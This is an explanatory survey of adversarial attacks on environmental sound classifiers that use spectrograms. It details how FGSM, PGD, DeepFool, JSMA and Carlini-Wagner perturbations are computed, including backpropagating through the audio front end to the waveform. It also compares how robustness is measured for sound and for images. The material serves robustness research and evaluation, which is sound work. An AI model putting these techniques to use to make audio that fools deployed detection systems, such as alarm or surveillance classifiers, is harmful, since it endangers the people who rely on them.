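# Adversarial vulnerability of environmental sound classifiers that use spectrograms, compared with image classifiers

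## Environmental sounds, spectrograms and adversarial examples

Environmental sound classification assigns a label such as "dog bark", "siren" or "rain" to a recording of everyday surroundings. Most classifiers first use a fixed calculation to turn the recording into a spectrogram, a two-dimensional array of the strength of each frequency band in each short slice of time. A neural network then processes that array much as it would process a photograph. Many of these networks came from image recognition almost unchanged. Image recognition researchers had already found that a small, deliberately computed change to the input can make such a network give a wrong label, even when a person notices no difference. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

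Sound classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. It is harder to say how closely their vulnerability matches that of image classifiers, because a spectrogram only looks like a picture. The front end, a series of calculations that converts sound into the array the network receives, discards some of the sound.

A wrong label matters most where someone acts on it. Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, mention surveillance systems that must not mistake an explosion for something harmless, and self-driving cars that must not miss a horn. *I'll Keep an Ear Out* (2026), a study of audio assistants for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, tests on a standard set of environmental sounds because its categories match what these users need to know about. In wildlife monitoring, the subject of *Can Tokens Compete?* (2026), a wrong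 label records the wrong bird. A bird survey seems an unlikely target for an attack, however. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, acknowledge that few people expect an attacker outside security applications, and use attacks as a stress test instead. Their attack computes a filter that roughly imitates a change of microphone or room, and a classifier that fails on it may well fail on a real change of microphone.

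### From a dog bark to an array of numbers

A microphone measures air pressure many times a second, and the waveform is the list of those measurements, called samples. At 22,050 samples a second, the default rate of the widely used Python library Librosa, a five-second recording of a dog barking contains 110,250 samples. A single sample contains almost no information about the dog. A bark is recognisable by how strongly it vibrates at different frequencies and how that pattern changes over a few tenths of a second.

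The front end first cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows. With common Librosa settings, each window is 2,048 samples long (about 93 milliseconds) and starts 512 samples (23 milliseconds) after the previous one. Nearly every sample therefore lies in four windows, and the bark yields 216 windows if the front end pads both ends of the recording. The front end also multiplies each window by a smooth curve that falls to zero at both edges, because a hard cut would show up as a click in the next step.

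Next comes the Fourier transform, which rewrites each window as a sum of sine waves. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019), in *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard formula. For a waveform a, a smoothing bump H of length N and a step of u samples between windows, it is

S[t, k] = Σₙ a[n] · H[n − t·u] · e^(−2πi·k·n/N)

where t counts the windows and k the frequencies. A window of 2,048 samples gives 1,025 distinct frequencies, from zero up to 11,025 Hz in steps of about 11 Hz. Each S[t, k] is a complex number, so it has a length and an angle. The length, or magnitude, is the strength of that sine wave in that window. The angle, or phase, is the point in its cycle at which the wave starts.

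The front end keeps the magnitudes and discards the phases. This mostly helps recognition, because two copies of the same bark that start a few milliseconds apart have very different phases but nearly the same magnitudes. However, the waveform no longer follows directly from what remains. Because the windows overlap, neighbouring columns of the array also constrain one another, so most arrays are not the spectrogram of any sound. Engineers call an array "consistent" if it is the spectrogram of some sound. Photographs have no equivalent restriction, because any grid of pixel values is a picture.

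A set of mel filters then pools the 1,025 frequencies into far fewer bands, commonly 64 or 128. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching how human hearing resolves pitch. Next, the program takes the logarithm of each band's strength, usually after adding a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero during silence. Because the logarithm turns ratios into differences, the faint hiss between barks stays visible beside the bark, and turning up the volume adds the same amount to every entry. With 128 bands, the result is a log-mel spectrogram of 128 by 216, or 27,648 numbers, a quarter as many as the waveform had. The bark appears as a narrow vertical smudge, often crossed by a few horizontal stripes at multiples of its pitch.

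Spectrogram settings vary between studies. In *General-purpose Tagging of Freesound Audio with AudioSet Labels*, Fonseca, Plakal and colleagues (2018) published a baseline system for a sound-recognition contest. It uses 25-millisecond windows every 10 milliseconds and 64 frequency bands. In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022) resize every spectrogram to 128 by 128, as one would a photo.

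Two other front ends recur in the attack literature. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) are the first few coefficients of a cosine transform applied to each column of the log-mel spectrogram. They describe the broad shape of the spectrum and omit its fine detail. Librosa keeps 20 per column by default, which reduces the bark to 4,320 numbers. The other front end is the wavelet spectrogram, which the studies label DWT. A Fourier window has the same length at all frequencies, and a longer window separates close pitches better but blurs the moment when the bark begins. A wavelet transform instead compares the waveform with copies of one short ripple, stretched for low frequencies and squeezed for high ones. The spectrogram keeps only the squared magnitude of the result, so it also discards phase.

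The choice of input affects accuracy even without an attack. In 2022, Esmaeilpour and colleagues trained the same network, ResNet-18, on all three kinds of input. Its best accuracy on a ten-class benchmark was 73.2% with MFCCs, 85.2% with plain Fourier spectrograms and 85.7% with wavelets. Keeping 13 coefficients instead of 20 or more lowered the MFCC models' accuracy by a further 14% on average.

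### The benchmarks

Four public collections supply nearly all the evidence, and all four consist of recordings that users uploaded to the sound-sharing site Freesound.

| Dataset | Clips | Classes | Clip length | Division for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-10 | 400 | 10 | 5 s | 5 folds |
| ESC-50 | 2,000 | 50 | 5 s | 5 folds |
| UrbanSound8K | 8,732 | 10 | up to 4 s | 10 folds |
| FSDKaggle2018 | 11,073 | 41 | 0.3 to 30 s | 9,473 training, 1,600 test |

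ESC-50 has 40 clips of each class, and the classes are loosely grouped into animals, natural soundscapes, human sounds other than speech, household sounds and urban noise. ESC-10 is a subset with ten classes: dog bark, rain, sea waves, crying baby, ticking clock, sneeze, helicopter, chainsaw, rooster and crackling fire. The folds are predefined groups of clips. Researchers train on all but one fold, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. According to Piczak's dataset page, *ESC-50*, fragments of the same original recording always share a fold. Otherwise a network could score well by recognising the recording rather than the type of sound.

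According to the same page, some of the Freesound recordings had already been processed in ways that may differ by class, mostly by band-limiting, which removes everything above or below a certain frequency. This leaves an empty stripe in the spectrogram. A network that learned to use this stripe to identify classes would be relying on a cue few listeners would notice, and very faint noise might be enough to disrupt that cue. Piczak left the flaw uncorrected so that new results would stay comparable with old ones.

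UrbanSound8K covers air conditioners, car horns, children playing, dog barks, drilling, idling engines, gun shots, jackhammers, sirens and street music. *Release of UrbanSound* (Salamon, 2014) announced it together with a parent collection of 27 hours of field recordings, with just over 3,000 labelled occurrences of these sounds. One siren can therefore supply several of the 8,732 excerpts, so the folds matter here as well. According to the dataset's description in the Python library soundata, sampling rates vary from file to file, and each excerpt is marked as a foreground or background sound.

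FSDKaggle2018 comes from a 2018 Kaggle contest. Only some of its classes are environmental sounds, as others include cellos and snare drums, and its labels are rougher. People checked the labels of 3,710 training clips. The labels for the other 5,763 came automatically from users' tags, and Fonseca and colleagues required an estimated quality of at least 65% in each class. They had people check the labels of every scored test clip. Subramanian and colleagues chose this dataset for their attacks because many contestants had published accurate models.

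Not every attack study uses the five official folds of ESC-50. In 2022, Esmaeilpour and colleagues held out 30% of the clips, which is not possible with five equal folds, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with the published scores.

### Why the networks came from image recognition

AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet are convolutional networks, which became known for recognising objects in photographs. They slide small grids of weights, often three by three, across the input and respond to local patterns, which later layers combine into larger ones. Spectrograms also have local patterns, such as the sharp upright edge where a bark begins or the slow curve of a siren. The designs were already available, as were versions with weights learned from large photo collections, which help when a benchmark has only 40 examples of a class. In 2022 Esmaeilpour and colleagues needed to replace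 only the first and last layers to use such networks on spectrograms.

Using image networks on spectrograms also worked. In the table of ESC-50 results that Piczak maintains, a random forest (a conventional classifier) using MFCCs and one other simple feature reaches 44.3% accuracy, and a small convolutional network designed for sound reaches 64.5%. The table also includes results from a 2017 study by Boddapati and colleagues, in which AlexNet reached 68.7% on spectrograms and GoogLeNet reached 73.2%. People who took the same test in a crowdsourced experiment got 81.3%.

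The obvious alternative to a spectrogram is to feed the network the waveform directly. Kong, Cao and colleagues (2019) observed in *PANNs* that earlier waveform networks had not outperformed those with log-mel input. They suggested that this was because waveform networks have no frequency axis, so they cannot easily recognise a pattern that recurs at another pitch. Spectrograms also differ from photographs in that moving a pattern up the frequency axis changes the sound, whereas moving a dog to the top of a photo leaves the dog unchanged. A bark moved up the axis becomes higher, perhaps like that of a smaller animal, and keeps its label only because the classes are broad.

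Kong and colleagues also changed how researchers train these models. They modelled a family of networks on the image networks AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, and trained them on AudioSet, a collection of about 1.9 million clips with 527 classes. Others could then fine-tune the trained networks on a small benchmark. The 14-layer one, CNN14, is still in common use. The models that overtook it are mostly transformers, which cut the spectrogram into patches, typically 16 by 16, and relate each patch to all the others. This use of patches also came from vision. Dettmer and colleagues treat one of these models, the Patchout Spectrogram Transformer (PaSST), as the state of the art.

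The strongest models now score about 98% on ESC-50. Piczak lists 95.7% for the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) of 2021, 98.1% for BEATs, a transformer from 2022, and 98.25% for a 2023 model that learned from written descriptions of sounds. *AudioFM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.2% for a vision transformer on 128-band log-mel spectrograms. Differences of a point or two mean little, since they depend on the version of the model and how it is tuned. For BEATs, *AudioFM* lists 95.6% for one version, and *Can Tokens Compete?* measured 95.8% with the network frozen and only a simple final classifier trained. High accuracy on ESC-50 also does not guarantee high accuracy on other recordings, as *Can Tokens Compete?* found that it did not predict which model would do best on bird recordings from the field.

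Much of the evidence on attacks concerns older and weaker networks than these. The two studies by Esmaeilpour and colleagues focus on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-18, and Subramanian and colleagues attacked five models from the 2018 contest. Dettmer's group, however, attacked both PaSST and CNN14.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered the effect in image classifiers in 2013. As Subramanian and colleagues recount, they found that a change too small to see, but computed and not random, could alter a network's output, and they put it down to blind spots left by training. In symbols, if f(x) is the label that the classifier gives to input x, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that

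f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

while a person would still give x + δ the old label. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered a different explanation. A network, they argued, behaves much like a straight-line function of its inputs, and it has a great many inputs. Nudge each of the 27,648 numbers in the dog's spectrogram by a tiny amount, always in the direction that hurts, and the effects add up. Random nudges mostly cancel out.

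That difference separates an adversarial example from a noisy one, and it is easy to measure in sound. Subramanian and colleagues added white noise with a hundredth of the original recording's power, which changed the predicted label for 21% of clips. Their two strongest attacks changed it for more than 99%, using perturbations with less than a ten-thousandth of the recording's power.

An image classifier receives the same array of pixels that a person looks at, so that array is the natural place to measure the size of a perturbation. With a sound classifier that uses spectrograms, the network receives the spectrogram, but a listener hears the waveform. An attacker can alter either one, and a change that looks small in the spectrogram is not necessarily quiet.

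Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, which is enough for a gunshot to go unnoticed. A targeted attack must produce one chosen label. For example, an attacker who wants to set off a false alarm must get a slammed door classified as a "gun shot". Targeted attacks are harder, and Subramanian and colleagues had markedly less success with them.

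Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can therefore compute the gradient, which describes how the network's error would respond to a small change in each number in the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. Subramanian and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who know the network's design and can see its outputs, and those who can do neither and must hope that an example made for another model also works on this one.

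For sound, the division between white-box and black-box attacks also affects where the attacker can make the change. In the white-box scenario of Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2022), the attacker feeds altered spectrograms directly to the network. In their black-box scenario, the attacker can only submit a recording and see the label, so the change has to be made in the audio and still be present after the front end processes it. The black-box scenario is much closer to what an outsider could do, because anyone able to alter the spectrogram inside a running system could more easily change the output label. High success rates against spectrograms are therefore good evidence of how sensitive the networks are, but weaker evidence of danger to a deployed system.

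## How an attack on a spectrogram classifier is computed

In all the attacks below, a white-box attacker starts by using the gradient to work out whether to raise or lower each number in a spectrogram. Researchers designed these attacks for images, but the same algorithms run on spectrograms without modification. The attacks differ in what counts as a small change and in how much computation they need.

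### The gradient of the loss

Training relies on the loss, a number that is near zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability and grows as that probability falls. The usual choice is cross-entropy,

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to the correct label y for the input x. Ordinary training holds the recordings fixed and computes how J would respond to a small change in each weight. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how J would respond to a small change in each entry of x. The result is the gradient, ∇ₓJ, an array of slopes the same size as the spectrogram. Both calculations use backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works back through the network layer by layer. One backward pass gives all 27,648 slopes for the dog bark.

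A much smaller classifier makes this easy to follow by hand. Suppose the input has only four frequency bins, with strengths on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier is linear. It multiplies each bin by a weight and adds a constant, the bias. A positive score means "dog bark" and a negative score means "rain". With x = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1), weights w = (1, −2, 0.5, 1) and a bias of 1.25, the score is

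1 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 1.25 = 0.20

The label is "dog bark", but the standard conversion from score to probability gives it only 55%. The gradient of the loss is −0.45 times the weights, or about (−0.45, 0.90, −0.23, −0.45). Raising the second bin or lowering any of the others therefore increases the loss.

The smallest change that turns the bark into rain depends on how one measures size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the measures that most image studies use:

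- The L∞ or maximum norm is the largest change to any single entry. If every bin moves by ε in the harmful direction, the score drops by (1 + 2 + 0.5 + 1) × ε = 4.5ε, so the label flips just above ε = 0.2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.044.
- The L2 or Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one. The weights have a Euclidean length of 2.5, so the shortest route to a score of zero is 0.2 / 2.5 = 0.08.
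- L0 is the number of entries that change at all. The second bin has the largest weight, and raising it alone from 0.8 to 0.9 brings the score to zero, a change of 0.1.

### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) produces the equal-change answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define it as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every entry moves up or down by exactly ε. With ε = 0.05, the four bins become (0.15, 0.85, 0.45, 0.05) and the score falls to −0.025, so the classifier outputs rain. For a linear two-class model like this one, the method is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the same maximum norm lowers the score further. The method needs only one backward pass.

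A variant divides the gradient by its Euclidean length instead of taking its signs, so entries with larger gradients change more. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, calls this variant "Fast Gradient L2". Esmaeilpour and colleagues give both versions in their 2022 study of environmental sounds.

In its original form FGSM is untargeted. It raises the loss for the correct label and accepts whichever wrong label results. To reach a chosen label t, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead:

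x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

Environmental sound studies differ on whether FGSM is a targeted attack. Esmaeilpour and colleagues classify it as targeted, and so do Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*. Both groups say they chose random wrong labels as targets, but the formula in the 2022 study has the plus sign of the untargeted version. Subramanian and colleagues ran FGSM untargeted.

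Targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent with two labels, but their success rates can differ widely with more. On the ten classes of UrbanSound8K, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, measured a success rate of 45% for untargeted FGSM and 12% for targeted FGSM. Carlini and Wagner found a wider gap on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes. With ε set as high as necessary, untargeted FGSM succeeded on every image, while FGSM targeting a randomly chosen label succeeded on only 2%. An FGSM success rate from a sound study is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attack was targeted and, if so, whether any wrong label counted as a success. Esmaeilpour and colleagues define their fooling rate as the share of adversarial spectrograms that the model misclassifies, which suggests that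 they counted any wrong label.

### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

A real network is not linear, so the slopes at x are only a guide to the slopes a little further on. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found that even very small FGSM perturbations halved the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier. Raising ε then made little further difference until it reached 32 of the 255 grey levels. Their remedy, the basic iterative method (BIM), takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

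xₙ₊₁ = clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)) )

The clip operation moves any entry that has changed by more than ε or left the valid range back to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level, and took ten of them for ε = 8. Each step requires one backward pass. In the four-bin example, five steps of 0.01 end exactly where one step of 0.05 does, because the slopes of a linear score always have the same signs. The sound studies use two versions of the attack. BIM-a stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-b runs for a fixed number of steps and usually produces a stronger example.

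Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard a version that starts from a random point within the budget and can be repeated from other starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several handwritten-digit images and small photos. The runs for each image ended at different perturbations but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which is why many later studies treat PGD as the standard test.

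However, PGD's success depends on its settings, such as the step size. *REVERB-FL* (2025), a study of audio classifiers that several parties train jointly, sets the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so the attack can change direction between steps. Bhattacharya and colleagues took ten steps, each as large as the whole budget, so an entry could only jump between its original value and the two extremes the budget allows. This may partly explain why their untargeted PGD succeeded on 50% of UrbanSound8K clips, hardly more than FGSM.

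### The nearest boundary: DeepFool

FGSM, BIM and PGD start from a budget and test whether it is enough. DeepFool estimates the smallest change that would be enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the linear case, where the shortest route to the boundary runs straight along the weights:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

Here f(x) is the score and ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights. For the four bins, r = −0.032 · w = (−0.032, 0.064, −0.016, −0.032), which has a length of 0.08. The second bin changes most because it affects the score most per unit of change.

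For a real network, DeepFool replaces the score near the current input with its straight-line approximation, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two labels, it estimates the distance to the boundary with every other label k,

|fₖ(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖∇fₖ(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖₂

and heads for the nearest. Each step therefore needs a gradient for every class, which means 50 on ESC-50. Finally, it multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 so that the input ends up just across the boundary. There is no guarantee that the result is the smallest possible change.

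Against the image network GoogLeNet, DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image, compared with 80 for FGSM, but its perturbations were on average about 25 times smaller in Euclidean length, which DeepFool minimises and FGSM doesn't. DeepFool's maximum-norm version gives 0.044 on the four bins, the same as FGSM.

DeepFool is untargeted by design because it moves the input toward the nearest decision boundary. Esmaeilpour and colleagues modified it to target a particular label, so it has to cross the boundary with that label even when another is closer. They averaged the results over the available labels.

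### A few large changes: JSMA

The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) keeps the number of altered entries small. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, begin with the Jacobian, a table of how each of the network's outputs responds to each input entry. From it they compute a score for every entry i, given a target label t:

S[i] = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · | Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ |

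where Fⱼ is the output for label j. The score is set to zero unless raising the entry would both increase the target's output and reduce the others' combined output. A second map does the same for entries that the attacker would lower. The attack changes the best entry by a fixed amount, recomputes the map, and continues until the label is t or it has altered too many entries.

In the four-bin example, the score serves as the output for "dog bark" and its negative as the output for "rain". The second bin then gets 2 × 2 = 4, the first and fourth get 1 each, and the third gets 0.25. JSMA picks the second bin, which needs a change of 0.1, but it does not minimize the size of that change. Papernot and colleagues attacked a handwritten digit classifier by raising each chosen pixel to full intensity. Doing the same here would raise the second bin to 1.0, twice the change needed. Their attack on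 digits reached the chosen label 97% of the time and altered 4% of the pixels on average.

In practice few single entries meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues search for pairs of entries that meet them together. This takes a lot of computation when the input is large. The dog bark's 27,648 numbers form about 382 million pairs, and the attack searches them again at every step. Carlini and Wagner could not run the pair search on ImageNet photos.

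### An explicit trade-off: Carlini-Wagner

Szegedy and colleagues' original attack minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the target label. Sound studies call it L-BFGS, after the optimisation routine it uses. Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum but replaced the loss. Their Euclidean version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

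The values Z are the network's raw scores for each label before it turns them into probabilities. With κ = 0, f is positive while any other label scores higher than the target t, and zero once none does. A larger κ means the network must make the mistake with more confidence. For an untargeted attack, f compares the correct label's score with the highest score among the other labels.

The constant c sets how much the label matters relative to the size of the change. On the four bins, f equals the score while the score is positive, and the best perturbation is −(c/2) · w. With c = 0.03 it stops halfway, at a score of about 0.11. At c = 0.064 it reaches the boundary and matches DeepFool's perturbation, with a length of 0.08. For a real network nobody knows the right c in advance, so the attack tries several values. When Carlini and Wagner compared ways of setting up the problem, they tried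 20 values for each image, with 10,000 optimisation steps each.

The attack also has to keep every entry within the valid range, so it writes each new entry as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over v. The software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) first rescales its input to that range. A log-mel spectrogram in decibels needs this rescaling because its entries can be negative or far above 1.

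Carlini and Wagner estimated that their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones for the Euclidean and maximum norms. Sound studies often save time by searching less. Bhattacharya and colleagues fixed c at 1 and took 50 steps. Their attack still took 6.1 seconds per UrbanSound8K clip, compared with 1.2 seconds for PGD and 0.7 for FGSM. With c fixed, the attack is unlikely to find the smallest perturbation that works.

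| Attack | What it keeps small | Answer on the four bins | Gradient computations on ESC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Largest change to any entry | 0.044 in every bin | 1 |
| BIM | Largest change to any entry | 0.044 in every bin | 91 (BIM-a), 183 (BIM-b) |
| DeepFool | Euclidean length | 0.08 in total | 129 |
| JSMA | Number of entries changed | 0.1 in the second bin | 209 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Euclidean length | 0.08 in total | 2,008 |

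The last column gives averages per batch of clips from Esmaeilpour and colleagues' attacks on ResNet-18 with plain Fourier spectrograms. FGSM needed the least computation and Carlini-Wagner the most under all the spectrogram settings, but the order of the other attacks varied.

### Where the change enters

The formulas apply to any array x, and sound studies have used three different ones.

Some studies save the spectrogram as an image and attack its pixels. Esmaeilpour and colleagues limit pixel values to between 0 and 255, the range of an 8-bit image. Methods from the image literature then apply directly, as does the problem of rounding, because pixel values must be whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding could undo their smallest perturbations, and repaired those by adjusting one pixel at a time. The change in sound strength that one grey level represents depends on how the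 image was made. If 256 levels cover a range of 80 decibels, one level is about 0.3 decibels, or 7% in power. In a colour spectrogram, each strength is assigned one colour, so an attack that alters red, green and blue separately can produce colours that don't correspond to any strength.

This requires white-box access and a way to replace the picture inside the running system.

**The spectrogram as numerical features.** Other studies perturb the log-mel values directly instead of an image of the spectrogram. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) apply PGD to these values, limiting the maximum norm of the perturbation. They also use an attack that needs no labels, because it replaces the loss with a measure of how much the network's internal representation of the recording changes. The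 attacks in *REVERB-FL* also perturb spectrogram arrays rather than the waveform.

Attacking a spectrogram requires the same access as attacking an image, but the perturbation limit ε is harder to compare between studies because its meaning depends on how the spectrogram is scaled. An ε of 0.01 is 0.01 decibels if the entries are in decibels, but 0.8 decibels if the program first scales an 80-decibel range to between 0 and 1. In both cases, the altered array may not be consistent, and making it consistent requires projecting it onto the set of arrays that real sounds can produce.

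The attacker can instead perturb the waveform by treating the front end as extra layers of the network and continuing backpropagation through it to the audio samples. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a front end for this purpose, whose Fourier transform, mel filters and logarithm all pass gradients back. Subramanian and colleagues also define their perturbations on the audio, although four of their five models take log-mel input.

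The mel filters only add up energies, so they are easy to reverse through. The logarithm has a slope of one divided by the band's energy (plus the small constant), which makes quiet bands far more sensitive than loud ones. Together these steps give g[t, k], the slope of the loss with respect to the squared magnitude |S[t, k]|² in window t at frequency k. The slope for sample n of the waveform a is then

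∂J/∂a[n] = Σₜ Σₖ g[t, k] · 2 Re( S*[t, k] · H[n − t·u] · e^(−2πi·k·n/N) )

where H, u and N mean the same as in the formula for S, Re is the real part and S* is the complex conjugate of S, which has the same length and the opposite angle. The phase that the front end discards on the way forward is therefore needed on the way back, and the attacker has it because the original recording is at hand. Each sample also collects contributions from every window that contains it.

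In one of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, the Carlini-Wagner attack put noise into the silence after a glockenspiel note. The steep slope of the logarithm may explain this, since a little energy there changes the log-mel values a great deal. In perfect digital silence, however, S and the slope are both zero, so an attack that starts exactly at the original recording cannot take its first step there. PGD avoids this problem by starting at a random point.

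A waveform attack requires the classifier's weights and the exact settings of its front end, but the attacker only has to supply a recording, and the result is always an actual sound. Attackers can also restrict the form of the changes, as Dettmer and colleagues do by allowing only filters, or use gradients from many clips to build one universal perturbation for all of them. Bhattacharya and colleagues avoid a separate search for each clip by using gradients from the classifier to train a second network that produces perturbations. Once trained, this network takes only 4 milliseconds per UrbanSound8K clip.

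An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly altered inputs and observing how the output changes. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues ran such an attack and note that it takes a very large number of queries. They call it black-box, but they ran it on spectrograms, so their attacker can bypass the front end and alter the spectrogram directly.

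## How robustness is measured for images and for sounds

Most image studies report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. Studies of environmental sound rarely set such a limit. They usually report how many attacks succeeded, how much computation the attacks took or how quiet the perturbation was, and none of these figures converts directly into robust accuracy.

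### Robust accuracy for images

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets an attack change each red, green or blue value by up to eight levels on a scale from 0 to 255. For ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly both without an attack and under every attack the researchers run within the budget. It therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy without an attack.

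Measured robustness also depends on the attack, because a model may withstand a weak attack and fail against a stronger one. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest decision boundary, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. Because Square uses no gradients, it can help detect gradient masking, in which a defence makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), FAB and Square found no adversarial examples that the two PGD versions had missed, which suggests that the tested models were not masking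 their gradients.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, because published robustness figures were often too high. In the late-2020 ranking for CIFAR-10, four published defences had a robust accuracy below 2%, and an undefended network with 94.78% clean accuracy had a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The researchers also invite attacks designed for specific defences, since a defence could otherwise be tuned to AutoAttack alone.

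Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44.04%, for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained for their PGD study, to 65.87%, for the leading model in late 2020. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 defended models in RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model for each set of images, with the best clean accuracy of any ordinary model beside it. CIFAR-100 has photos like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

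| Images | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All three leaders date from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing newer in the ranking. They are also very large networks, so ResNet-18, the main network in Esmaeilpour and colleagues' experiments, is a fairer comparison for the sound studies. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a ResNet-18 reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 after a fast form of adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples computed during training.

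A robust accuracy figure means little without the perturbation budget at which it was measured. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, with PGD-based training, a similar small network had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

The choice of 8/255 is a convention, and not everyone accepts it. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), AutoAttack at this budget alters CIFAR-10 images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images, so few such attacks would succeed in practice. This is a reasonable objection to using robust accuracy to predict how models will perform against real attacks, but it matters less for comparing models, which only requires that everyone use the same budget.

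### Fooling rates and attack costs for sound

As of December 2026, there appears to be no equivalent of RobustBench for environmental sound, or for non-speech audio in general. The closest benchmark is *DHAuDS* (Shao, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well audio classifiers adapt to mixtures of background noise whose severity keeps changing. It covers accidental corruption, not deliberate attacks. Each attack study on environmental sound has therefore chosen its own measures.

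The most common measure is the fooling rate, which has two definitions. Esmaeilpour and colleagues count misclassified adversarial examples, while Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, a study of spoken commands, count the recordings whose predicted label changes. The difference matters when a model makes many mistakes before any attack. For example, if a classifier has 70% clean accuracy and the attacker changes nothing, the fooling rate over all clips is 30% by the first definition and 0% by the second. Attacking only clips that the model classifies correctly removes the discrepancy, but then the fooling rate no longer reflects clean accuracy. Neither definition accounts for the size of the perturbation.

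Esmaeilpour and colleagues and Alfonso Sallo and colleagues both report how well attacks fool a classifier as an "AUC score". AUC usually means the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve. This area equals the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. A fooling rate of 0.5, however, means that half the attacks worked. In their 2022 study, Esmaeilpour and colleagues say they use the AUC to measure the share of adversarial spectrograms that a model gets right or wrong, but they do not specify which two groups the curve separates. They also compare the scores with a 90% threshold, so a score of 0.95 probably means that about 95% of the attacks succeeded. Because this is an inference, the scores are safer as a rough guide than as exact percentages.

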